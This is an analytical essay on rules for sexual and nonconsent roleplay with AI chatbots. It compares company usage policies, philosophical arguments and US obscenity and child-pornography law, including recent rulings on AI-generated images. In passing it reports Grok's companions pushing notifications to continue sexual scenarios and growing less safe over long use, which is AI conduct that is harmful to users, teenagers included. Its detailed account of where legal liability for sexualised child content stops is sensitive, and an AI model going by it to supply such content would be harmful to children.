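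Many people who defend nonconsent roleplay between adults would refuse any sexual scene with a minor character. They need a further reason for this distinction, because an invented child is no more a victim than an invented adult. They might point to the risk to real children or to what such a scene expresses. Malcolm and Prostasia do not need one, since they defend fiction about both, but they have to accept a conclusion that most people find repellent.

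This argument doesn't cover roleplay about real people, because such roleplay depicts someone who exists. It also doesn't cover users who are minors, because it is based on the freedom of adults.

The outlet hypothesis applies to almost the opposite cases. It mainly concerns minor characters and does little to support the ordinary adult who enjoys a frightening story. A user who plays the captive isn't using fiction as a substitute for committing an offence, and many users would resent being defended as potential offenders.

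Companies could refuse to write these scenes even if the courts fully protected them. On 25 August 2026 a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the possession at home of AI-generated images that depict no particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026). The Independent reported that the defendant had relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 ruling about obscene material in the home. A right to possess something at home doesn't require anyone to supply it, and a company that declines to write a scene can also invoke free speech.

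Users who want more from companies need a different argument. They could argue that a company shouldn't suddenly remove a feature people rely on, as Replika did, or that writers suffer if all the best models refuse the same subjects. These arguments support clear rules, fair warning and filters that adults can adjust, but they don't entitle anyone to a particular scene.

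## The case for separate rules for minors, adults and real people

A middle position accepts part of each case by setting a separate rule for each kind of scene. Someone who holds it may want an AI system to refuse every sexual scene with a child character and still let an adult write a frightening story about other adults. No user may have sexual roleplay with a character who is a minor, or who appears to be one, whatever age the creator typed. Adults may have nonconsent roleplay between fictional adults if certain conditions hold. Scenes that sexualise or abuse a real person need that person's consent, or the system refuses them outright. Users under 18 get no sexual or abusive roleplay.

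### Conditions for nonconsent roleplay

The conditions for scenes that depict the abuse of fictional adults are that the user is a verified adult, has explicitly asked for such scenes, and can stop them, and that the AI does not praise real abuse.

The age check keeps children out, but it reduces adults' privacy somewhat. *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* (Becher, 2025) explains that OpenAI's software guesses a user's age from signals such as word choice, topics and hours of activity, and that an adult mistaken for a minor can upload a government ID and a selfie to prove their age. OpenAI also stores ChatGPT conversations, including explicit ones. One company could then hold both a person's passport photo and a record of their rape fantasies, and some adults would rather use a site that doesn't require identification.

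An explicit opt-in protects users who don't want scenes that simulate the assault of adults. It needs to be separate from the switch for other adult content, because a user who asks for a love scene may not want an assault.

Users need a way to stop the roleplay that does more than close the app. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, found in its risk assessment of Grok that the app sent push notifications to continue sexual scenarios. A proper stop command would end the scene, make the AI drop its character and prevent such notifications.

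The ban on praise is the hardest condition to apply. A villain may boast within the story, but the system should not tell the user that real victims enjoy what happens to them. But in a roleplay, nearly everything the system writes is in a character's voice. In many romance stories, captives fall in love with their captors, and a strict reviewer could count each of these stories as an endorsement of abuse.

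One argument for setting conditions rather than a flat ban is that people break flat bans. The forum post *OpenAI's NSFW policy* notes that people were already sexting with ChatGPT and ignoring its warnings. These users have no opt-in or stop command.

### What companies have put in writing

Most large companies have a public usage policy, which binds users and developers, and some also publish rules for how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), in the version dated 27 October 2025, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Grok falls under SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which ConductAtlas lists as xAI's policy and dates to 14 August 2026. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited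 Content* reproduces a clause from Character.AI's community guidelines as of 11 May 2026. The table uses the December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy.

| Service | Minor characters | Fictional adults | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "sexualizing children" | No "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" | No likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" |
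| Anthropic | No sexualising minors, "including in fictional settings or via roleplay" | No "erotic chats"; no glorifying of sexual violence | No intimate imagery without consent; no deceptive impersonation |
| Grok (SpaceXSI) | No "sexualizing or exploiting children" | Standing instructions in autumn 2025 set no limit on dark or violent themes | No "undressing or nudifying"; no pornographic likenesses |
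| Character.AI (ConductAtlas) | No "child exploitation or abuse imagery"; no grooming | No "pornographic content, and nudity" | No separate mention in this clause |
| Google | No content related to child sexual abuse | No content made for sexual gratification | No intimate imagery without consent; no deceptive impersonation |

All five forbid the sexual exploitation of children, but only some make it clear that the ban covers fiction. Anthropic says so most plainly, and its developer guidance applies the ban to every product, large or small, built on its models. OpenAI's policy forbids "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", but the phrase appears in a list about teenagers' use of the service, so "underaged" could describe the user or the character. OpenAI's Model Spec removes the doubt by prohibiting sexual content involving minors "whether fictional or real", and its *Combating online child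 sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) likewise treats fictional stories that sexualise minors as violations. It is unclear whether the wording for Grok covers invented children or only real ones.

None of these clauses addresses characters who appear to be minors. Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18 regardless of local law, which doesn't settle the case of a character who is described as a child but has a stated age of 19.

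The companies differ more on fictional adults. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out erotica and "depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities", except where a scientific, historical, news or artistic context makes them appropriate. OpenAI explains in an account of how the document works that neither users nor developers can override this rule. But OpenAI ranks it below the ban on sexual content about minors. This ranking reflects the middle position, because the company could relax the rule for some products and leave the ban on content about minors untouched.

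Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited depicting sexual violence, whereas the current one prohibits promoting, trivialising or glorifying it. A novelist can now argue that a grim, non-explicit assault scene is allowed. The change makes little difference to roleplay, because Anthropic still bans all erotic chats. Grok is far more permissive. Common Sense Media found that Grok's companion characters took part in "uncensored erotic roleplay", and reported that even companions built for teenagers became less safe over long use.

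The rules on real people mostly concern pictures and deception. An earlier, shorter version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Grok already banned pornographic likenesses. The current version also bans undressing people in images, which xAI moved to block in January 2026 after public criticism, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). A private text chat in which a user assaults a character based on a colleague produces no image and deceives nobody. A company could still treat it as harassment or block it under a general ban on erotica, but few of the clauses written for real people clearly cover it.

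A company's public rules may also differ from its instructions to staff. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards for its chatbots had allowed romantic conversation with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

Another Anthropic rule that mentions abuse protects the model. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) reported the ban on 8 October 2026. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) says the ban targets extreme and deliberate cruelty towards Claude, not ordinary frustration, criticism or testing. Dark creative themes are also exempt, according to *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026), so writing a sadistic villain doesn't break the rule.

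### OpenAI's shelved plan for adults

OpenAI came closest to adopting the middle position. Its Model Spec reports that many users and developers have asked for a "grown-up mode" since the first version in May 2024. OpenAI was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings while drawing "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would get erotica in ChatGPT. That December, Becher expected the feature in early 2026.

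ChatGPT's adult mode has not launched. OpenAI delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company wanted research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported. In September, the Brazilian newspaper column Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found that there was still no launch date and the old limits applied. The usage policies that took effect in November do not mention an adult mode.

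Even a launch might not have permitted nonconsent roleplay. The Model Spec puts erotica, nonconsensual scenes and extreme gore under one rule, but OpenAI's note about relaxing that rule mentions only erotica and gore.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec, the first of which puts their safety ahead of other goals. In August 2026, it launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that this version has tighter limits on explicit content and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. Elgan argues that the launch proves the company can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. A supporter of separate rules would answer that adults may reasonably want things that children should not have.

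### The gamer's dilemma

The middle position still needs a reason for treating an invented child differently from an invented adult. Morgan Luck's gamer's dilemma is a closely related problem.

Luck starts from the usual defence of violent video games, that killing a character is acceptable because nobody gets hurt. The same defence covers a game in which the player sexually abuses a child character, but almost nobody accepts such a game. Gamers must therefore find a morally relevant difference between the two acts, accept virtual child abuse, or reject virtual murder.

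The fact that society tolerates virtual murder but not virtual abuse doesn't justify treating them differently, because that is the judgment that needs defending, and societies have been wrong before. The gamer could justify the distinction by showing that virtual abuse leads to real abuse and that virtual murder doesn't lead to real murder, but Luck did not think there was evidence for this.

A third answer is that players usually kill in order to win, whereas a player who abuses a child character presumably enjoys the abuse itself. But some players shoot bystanders purely for fun, and most people still think the game acceptable. And making child abuse necessary to win would not make a game acceptable. Another answer is that children deserve special protection. But then murdering a child character should be at least as bad as abusing one, since murder is usually considered the worse crime.

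Christopher Bartel argued in *Resolving the gamer's dilemma* (2012) that virtual child abuse is a form of child pornography, which virtual murder is not. He adopted Levy's claim that such material harms women by making inequality erotic. His argument works for games that show the abuse. It doesn't cover a game that cuts away before the abuse happens, though many people would object to that game too.

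Rami Ali, in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma* (2015), rejected the idea that virtual murder is always acceptable and virtual child molestation never is. He thought either act might have a place in a game that tells a serious story, but that either is objectionable in a game that simulates it for its own sake. This view would allow a good deal of fiction about abuse, but it is difficult to apply to a chatbot because the same conversation can be a story in one message and a simulation in the next.

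Patridge's appeal to social meaning avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a prediction about later behaviour. But the social meaning of an image can vary between societies, so it is an awkward basis for a rule that a company applies worldwide.

### Two kinds of sexual scene

The dilemma is only partly helpful here, because the middle position has to separate child abuse from rape, and most people don't accept virtual rape the way they accept virtual murder. *RapeLay*, a Japanese computer game in which the player assaults women, caused an international outcry in 2009, and Amazon removed it from sale. Several of the best answers to Luck, such as those about arousal and inequality, apply to virtual rape as well as virtual child abuse.

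A more promising difference is what the user could want in real life. Some adults agree to act out force, with a signal that ends the scene. A person who enjoys nonconsent roleplay may want only this consensual version, or nothing beyond the fantasy. Sex with a child has no consensual version, so if the roleplay feeds a wish for the real thing, acting on that wish would always harm a child.

The roles users take support the same conclusion, since a user who plays the captive in a story about adults is not plausibly rehearsing a crime.

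This reasoning has a gap, because an age check and an opt-in will admit a user who plays the rapist and would like to be one. His scene may look exactly like that of a user with no such wish. The middle position accepts this risk for the sake of the larger number of adults who, its supporters assume, mean no harm. It makes no similar allowance for characters who are minors, where the fiction lost is of much less value and the possible victims are less able to protect themselves. A company can reasonably base its rules on this judgment about risks and losses, but someone who thinks the scenes are wrong in themselves will find it irrelevant.

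### Danaher's argument and its exception

Danaher's *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* is the most developed argument of that second kind. Its first premise is that criminal law may properly regulate conduct that is morally wrong even if it has no harmful effects on other people, a view philosophers call legal moralism. Its second premise is that purely robotic rape and purely robotic child sexual abuse are wrong in this way. Danaher concludes that the law may properly regulate both.

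Many liberals reject the first premise because they think the state should punish only conduct that harms or endangers someone. They would therefore reject the argument as a case for prison, even if they found the robot distasteful. A company that accepts the second premise has a reason not to sell the product, whether or not it accepts the first.

The second premise weakens the case for separate rules, since Danaher applies it to both rape and child abuse. He comes closer to the middle position when he makes an exception for robots built for women who fantasise about being the victim. The exception depends on who the user is and which part they play, so the theme of a scene can't by itself determine whether it is acceptable. A chatbot company that followed him would let a user play the captive and would give much closer scrutiny to a user who keeps overriding a character's clear refusal.

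His argument gets stronger as the machine becomes more humanlike, so it also suggests more caution about a chat with a realistic voice than about text alone.

### When the character is a real person

If someone builds a character from a former partner's name and messages and uses it for rape scenes, she may find out and feel watched, humiliated and afraid of what might happen next. If the creator makes the character public, strangers can use it in the same way.

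The private case is harder. In 2020, Carl Öhman described a "pervert's dilemma", modelled on Luck's. Most people think it is permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about someone, but not to make a pornographic deepfake of her for private use. Öhman could find no moral difference between the two acts on their own. He argued that the deepfake is wrong because of the wider practice it belongs to, which overwhelmingly targets women and plays a part in how a society degrades them.

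A text roleplay about a real person falls between a daydream and a deepfake. It doesn't show the person's face, but the system supplies words they never said, and the operator may keep a record that can leak. A cloned voice moves it closer to a deepfake. These features justify a stricter rule for real people than for fictional adults, even without relying on Öhman's claim about society.

The rule for real people should be either a ban or a consent requirement, depending on what it covers. For sexual scenes, a consent requirement works in principle, as when two partners agree to use each other's likeness. But an operator can't easily check that the person agreed, and the dead can't consent, so a ban is simpler.

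A rule requiring consent for every portrayal of a real person would be too broad. A survivor would need her abuser's permission to rehearse confronting him. The rule would also stop political satire, which Anthropic protects by exempting "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its ban on impersonation. A narrower rule would forbid only scenes that sexualise the real person or make them the target of abuse. Roleplay about a real child belongs under the absolute bar.

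### Exceptions and their limits

The first exception is for non-sexual stories about abuse. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant declines to write a sexual story with an under-age character and instead offers a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences, without sexual detail.

Education is another common exception. OpenAI allows discussion in non-graphic educational settings and asks for a factual tone. Google's policy is looser and may allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Because users can falsely claim any of these purposes, OpenAI limits the content as well as the purpose.

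OpenAI permits non-graphic references to rape or abuse in survivors' personal accounts, but its rules are stricter for accounts of childhood abuse. Its models may normally translate or edit sensitive text that a user supplies, even text they would refuse to write, but not sexual content involving minors. A woman assaulted at 30 could get help editing an explicit memoir, while one assaulted at 13 could get help only with the non-graphic parts. The stricter rule prevents offenders from passing off fantasies as memoir, but it also denies some survivors help with the graphic parts of their own accounts.

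Simulated child witnesses are the exception that looks most like forbidden roleplay. Police officers and social workers who interview children after suspected abuse need to ask open questions, because leading questions can distort a child's account. These interviewers can't practise on real children. Francesco Pompedda and colleagues (2015) had trainees interview computer-generated children whose answers depended on the type of question, following rules based on research into children's memory. Trainees who received feedback asked better questions. Norwegian researchers have since used language models to produce the child's replies.

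Such a witness is a child character who talks about sexual abuse, so a filter that checks only for those two features would block it. But the interviewer is trying to find out what happened, and neither party acts out the abuse. An operator can keep the answers non-graphic and restrict access to trained staff. It is unclear whether company rules allow these tools. Anthropic's ban on facilitating grooming includes "generating content designed to impersonate a minor", which literally describes the witness, although the tool's purpose is the opposite of grooming. The special-access programmes that Anthropic names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI may grant approved partners case-by-case exceptions to its usage policies, but the Model Spec's ban on sexual content about minors applies in all circumstances, so a training tool would have to stay within the allowance for non-graphic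 education.

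## What United States law forbids in images and in text

American law can punish an obscene drawing more severely than a written version of the same scene. Someone who distributes an obscene drawing of an invented child faces up to 20 years in federal prison. Sending an obscene story about the same child over the internet carries a maximum of five years for a first offence, and writing such a story and keeping it at home probably breaks no federal law. These differences stem from Supreme Court decisions about films, photographs and early computer graphics. In August 2026 a federal appeals court applied those decisions to AI-generated images, but openly expressed misgivings about doing so.

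### Obscenity and the private home

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing most speech, but it doesn't protect obscenity. Since *Miller v. California* (1973), a work has counted as obscene only if it meets all three parts of a test:

1. The average person, judging by the present standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
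2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Jurors apply their own community's standards to the first two parts, so the same work could be obscene in one town but not another. For the third part, they ask what a reasonable person would think. Appeals courts then examine the material themselves. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a film was not obscene even though a jury had found it so.

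The Court had already limited the government's power over obscenity in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), four years before *Miller*. Police found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The state argued that it could protect people's minds from such material. The Court overturned the conviction, saying that the government had no business deciding what a man alone at home may read or watch.

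This right, which let Stanley keep his films, is narrow. In later cases the Court held that it doesn't allow anyone to sell obscene material, carry it across state lines or import it, even for private use. These limits on supply matter for chatbots because most users get their text from a company's computers somewhere else.

### Why real children changed the rule

Prosecutors don't have to show that sexual images of real children are obscene. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a man who sold two such films of young boys to an undercover police officer. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect this material, mainly because of the harm to the children in it. A film is a permanent record of the abuse and hurts the child again as it circulates, and being able to sell films gives people a reason to make more.

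*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended the rule to private homes. Police had found four photographs in the defendant's house, and he argued that *Stanley* protected him. The Court rejected this argument because Georgia had tried to protect Stanley's mind, whereas Ohio wanted to protect children by destroying the market for the pictures. The Court added that offenders use such pictures to draw other children into sexual activity.

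The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated images made without any child. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged this provision, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The provision wasn't limited to obscene images, so *Miller* couldn't justify it. *Ferber* couldn't either, because its reasoning depended on harm to the children who were filmed. The Court also rejected the government's four other arguments.

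| The government's argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Offenders could use virtual images to seduce children. | The government can't ban material that is fit for adults because a child might see it. |
| Virtual images whet paedophiles' appetites and encourage abuse. | A tendency to encourage crime isn't enough, and the government had shown only a remote connection. |
| A ban would help to eliminate the market for images of real children. | This is implausible, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing real children if virtual images would do. |
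| Virtual images make it hard to prove that other images show real children. | The government can't suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech. |

People who want AI systems to refuse sexual roleplay with minor characters still rely on the first two arguments. The Court's answer to the third resembles the outlet hypothesis but concerns producers instead of users. It assumes that a good enough substitute would displace material made with real children. The Court treated this as common sense and cited no evidence for it.

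The Court didn't rule on "morphed" images, which alter innocent pictures of real children so that the children appear to be in sexual scenes, because nobody had challenged that part of the Act. It did say that such images affect the interests of real children and are closer to those in *Ferber*.

### Section 1466A and the invented child

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which again based a ban on obscenity. The Act created section 1466A of title 18, the federal criminal code. The section covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture or painting, if it shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. The minor need not exist. One subsection punishes people who produce, distribute or receive such an image, or possess it with intent to distribute it. Another, with lower penalties, punishes simple possession.

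The section also has an alternative test that leaves out most of *Miller*. An image qualifies if it appears to show a minor in sexual intercourse and lacks serious value, whether or not it offends community standards. This test is much harder to defend under the Constitution, and a federal judge in Iowa held it invalid in *United States v. Handley* (2008).

The PROTECT Act also rewrote the federal definition of child pornography to include computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. A defendant has a complete defence if he can prove that nobody used a real child to make the image. In 2003 that defence would seldom have succeeded. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) quotes a Senate report from that year predicting that wholly virtual images would remain prohibitively expensive for the foreseeable future, but anyone can now make them cheaply.

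In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit rejected Seaton's argument that section 1466A requires a real minor. According to the opinion, officers found three sexual anime images of boys on his computer. Nobody could mistake these images for photographs. The trial also involved about 300 images of real children in a part of his hard drive that his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, say he could not open.

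In March 2026 his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They argued that a crude cartoon from someone's imagination can't be obscene, and that courts shouldn't treat it like an AI-generated image. The government waived its right to reply in a one-page letter, *Waiver* (Sauer, 2026), as it often does with petitions it expects to fail. The Supreme Court doesn't appear to have taken the case. Five months later, two appeals judges still hoped it would give guidance "if an appropriate case should arise".

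### The Anderegg decision

Those judges were deciding a case in the government's ongoing Wisconsin prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account. Investigators linthe sender's account to Anderegg and searched his home. The government alleges that he used Stable Diffusion, an image generator installed on his laptop, to make hundreds of realistic images. It concedes that the images in the charges don't depict any real child.

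A grand jury charged Steven Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and he also faces a charge of transferring such material to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge because of *Stanley* and left the other three in place. The government appealed, and a three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026 in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026).

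The government argued that the case differed from *Stanley* in two ways. First, it said Anderegg's possession involved interstate commerce because his laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges answered that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Second, the government argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults. The judges found no support for this in the decision, which depended on where the films were rather than what they showed.

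The remaining question was whether virtual images are dangerous enough to justify an exception like the one in *Osborne*. As the opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) shows, the government repeated the four arguments that had failed in 2002. Its one new point was that the earlier law had covered images that weren't obscene, while section 1466A covers only obscene ones. The judges thought this made no difference, because the reasons offered for the ban were the same. They admitted to "some misgivings" about following a decision that predates modern image generators, but said that only the Supreme Court could change it.

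The court held only that the government can't use section 1466A to punish Anderegg for possessing these images at home. It didn't strike down the section, and he still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor.

The production charge could greatly reduce the protection that a right to possession gives. Someone who keeps an AI-generated image has often made it himself, and producing an obscene image of a minor is a separate and more serious offence. Stanley could own his films without making them. The Seventh Circuit didn't decide whether someone has a right to make such an image at home for his own use, since the appeal concerned only possession.

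A later prosecution could also succeed on better evidence. The 2002 decision left room for the government to show "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and the abuse of children. In Anderegg's case the government offered no new support for such a connection, and the judges' own brief look at the research was inconclusive. They therefore found that the government hadn't shown the kind of harm the Supreme Court requires, not that virtual images are harmless.

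Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, so two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for more guidance. They pointed out that Justice Thomas wrote in 2002 that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that some images show real children, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some virtual ones. According to experts the concurrence cites, technology may have reached that point. Realistic fakes take up investigators' time, and offenders can disguise pictures of real children as computer-generated.

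The concurrence also raised an argument the government hadn't made. Researchers found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset for training image generators. If demand for AI-generated images increases demand for real ones to train on, a ban would help protect children in the way *Osborne* allows. The judges said the record contained too little evidence to settle this.

No rehearing or petition to the Supreme Court had come to light by early December 2026. The government ordinarily had until 23 November to file a petition, but a justice can extend that deadline by up to 60 days. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Calvert (2026) argues that the case shows why the Court needs to clarify how obscenity and child pornography law apply to generative AI.

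### When there are only words

Neither section 1466A nor the federal definition of child pornography covers text, so prosecutors have to use general obscenity law against written roleplay. Section 1462 of the criminal code forbids sending or receiving obscene material through an interactive computer service, and section 1466 forbids selling it as a business. Neither of these sections mentions children, so both could also apply to nonconsent roleplay between fictional adults.

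The Supreme Court decided in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that words alone can be obscene, although it said it examines judgments about books with particular rigour. *United States v. Whorley* (2008) is the closest of the older cases to a private chat. Dwight Whorley used a public computer at a Virginia employment office to receive sexual cartoons of children and to exchange emails that described the sexual abuse of children. The Fourth Circuit upheld his convictions, including those for text-only emails. One judge dissented in part, arguing that the First Amendment protected such written fantasies. In *United States v. McCoy*, a federal court in Georgia convicted a man who had used the internet to publish stories about the sexual abuse of children, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

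The most detailed ruling on text is the Fifth Circuit's decision in *United States of America versus Thomas Alan Arthur* (Higginson, 2022). Arthur ran a website from his home in Texas from the 1990s until 2019. The site held more than 25,000 erotic stories by several thousand authors, and many of the stories described the rape, murder and sexual abuse of children. Visitors could read some stories for free but needed a paid subscription for full access. The government charged Arthur over five stories by other people, three drawings that authors used as profile pictures, and the business as a whole. Its case about the business relied partly on two stories Arthur had written himself. A jury convicted him on all nine counts, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

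The appeals court examined the material independently and upheld eight of the nine convictions. It found that the stories described extreme sexual violence and "almost nothing else". Arthur had compared them to *Lolita* and *The Color Purple*, but the court thought they had hardly any plot and no aim beyond portraying the abuse. It overturned the conviction for one of the drawings, a simple sketch of an adolescent alone, finding it not patently offensive because it showed nothing violent or forced. That count had accounted for 20 of the 40 years, so the court sent the case back for a new sentence.

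Arthur's only witness was David Ley, a psychologist and sex therapist who would have told the jury that the material had literary, artistic and scientific value. The trial judge excluded him minutes before the trial began. All three appeals judges thought this was a mistake, but two were sure that Ley wouldn't have changed the verdict. Judge Dennis disagreed and wanted a new trial. He noted that Ley would have cited research suggesting that such stories can help some people with paedophilic disorder and make them less likely to offend. Dennis thought jurors were unlikely to think of this benefit on their own. On his view, the outlet hypothesis could be part of a defence under the third part of the *Miller* test. The majority replied that scientists' interest in studying a story doesn't give the story itself scientific value.

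The ruling could affect many people. The government told the court that everyone who used Arthur's website risked a felony charge for possessing obscene material. Higginson put the number at thousands of people, if not millions, and said this was a reason for judges to review the material with special care. The government may have been wrong about those users, because *Stanley* protects possession at home, so its theory would have to depend on how they received the stories.

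*Miller* is harder to apply to a chat than to a story. Jurors must judge a work as a whole, but a roleplay can run for months, with weeks of ordinary conversation around a few violent scenes. A jury that saw only those scenes might find as little plot in them as in Arthur's stories, while a jury that read the whole transcript might find it closer to a badly written novel. Community standards are also awkward to apply to a conversation that was meant to be private.

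The closest case for scenes about adults is *United States v. Ragsdale* (2005), in which the Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions of a couple who sold videos that simulated rape. Higginson describes it as one of the few obscenity cases the court had decided in recent decades. An adult who writes a kidnapping story with a chatbot is therefore at little practical risk, although the statutes do not exempt them.

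The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images, but it covers only visual material. Laws on obscenity, threats or harassment could apply to a sexual chat about a colleague, depending on what the user wrote and whom he sent it to.

### Fantasy and real plans

Prosecutors can also use written fantasies as evidence of another crime. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, chatted with people he met on a fetish website about kidnapping, torturing and eating women. Some of the women were real, including his wife. A jury convicted him of conspiring to kidnap. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and in *United States v. Valle* (2015) the Second Circuit agreed by two votes to one that the evidence didn't show a real plan.

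The prosecution accepted that most of Valle's conversations were fantasy and relied on a few that it considered serious. The judges couldn't find a reliable difference between the two groups. In both, Valle made up details about himself and the women, and the dates for supposed kidnappings passed without either him or the other person mentioning them. A conspiracy requires people who genuinely agree to commit a crime, and the court refused to infer an agreement from how ugly the fantasies were.

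A user who has the same conversation with a chatbot is even further from a conspiracy, since no other person is there to agree with him. But the transcript could still help prove a different offence. If he also looked up a real woman's address and bought restraints, prosecutors could treat those steps as the criminal act and use the chat as evidence of his intent.

The distinction also matters when the other party is a human who claims to be a child. Dennis cites *United States v. Soler-Montalvo* (2022), in which the defendant wanted an expert to testify that his online conduct was fantasy roleplay and not an attempt to prey on a child. The trial court refused to hear the expert, and the First Circuit held that this could have affected the verdict. A man who types to a character on a companion app has a much simpler defence, because he knows there is no child.

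### The Texas law on chatbots that imitate children

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits intentionally developing or distributing an AI system that holds text conversations simulating or describing sexual conduct while it impersonates or imitates a child under 18. The ban applies even if the conversation isn't obscene. It covers people who build or supply the system, but not users who only chat with it.

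The Act's intent requirement is ambiguous. On a strict reading, a company breaks the law only if it intends its system to have sexual conversations while posing as a child, as the operator of an app that advertises such characters plainly would. On a looser reading, a company breaks the law if it intentionally releases a system that has such conversations, even if it didn't intend them. The strict reading is more plausible, partly because the Act also protects a company when somebody else misuses its system. Under that reading, the ban would not cover a general chatbot that a user manipulates into such a conversation. A platform that keeps hosting popular characters of this kind after users have reported them would be harder to judge.

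The word "imitates" may also cover apparent minors, since a character can talk and act like a young child whatever age its profile states.

The penalties are civil. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and they must first give the company notice and 60 days to fix the problem. If the company doesn't, a court can order it to pay $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it could not. A continuing violation can cost another $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

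A company challenging the Texas law in court would probably cite *Free Speech Coalition* first. The law restricts speech based on its content, applies even when no real child is involved, and isn't limited to obscenity. It makes no exception for serious fiction or education. Read literally, it would cover the simulated child witnesses that police officers use to practise interviews, because these describe sexual abuse in a child's voice.

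Texas could reply that it is regulating how companies design a product, not what anyone may say or read. Courts haven't settled whether that argument works for chatbots. In a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Texas could also cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld the state's age checks for pornography sites. But that law kept only children from seeing the material, while the chatbot law applies even if every user is an adult. The chatbot law would probably survive for obscene conversations and for chats with minors, and a court would probably be sceptical of the rest.

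A separate Texas law has made it a crime since September 2025 to possess obscene visual material that appears to show a child, including cartoons and AI-generated pictures. According to WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026), the Anderegg decision creates a potential constitutional test for Texas law. The Seventh Circuit's rulings don't bind courts in Texas, but a defendant there who kept such images at home could make the same argument from *Stanley*.

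California's Senate Bill 243 came into force on the same day as the Texas chatbot law. It requires companion chatbot operators who know that a user is a minor to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. Because this rule depends on the user's age and the Texas ban depends on the character's, an adult's sexual roleplay with a child character could break the Texas law but not California's.

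### One scene in four forms

If an adult in Wisconsin creates a sexual scene that involves a child, how federal law applies to him depends on the scene's form and where he keeps it.

In the first version, the child is invented and the scene is a text chat with a model running on his own computer. Section 1466A doesn't apply because there is no image. He hasn't sent the text to anyone or received it from anyone, so section 1462 doesn't seem to apply either. Even if a jury would find the chat obscene, *Stanley* protects him while he keeps it at home. He would lose that protection if he posted the transcript on a website, because he would be sending obscene material over the internet, as Arthur did.

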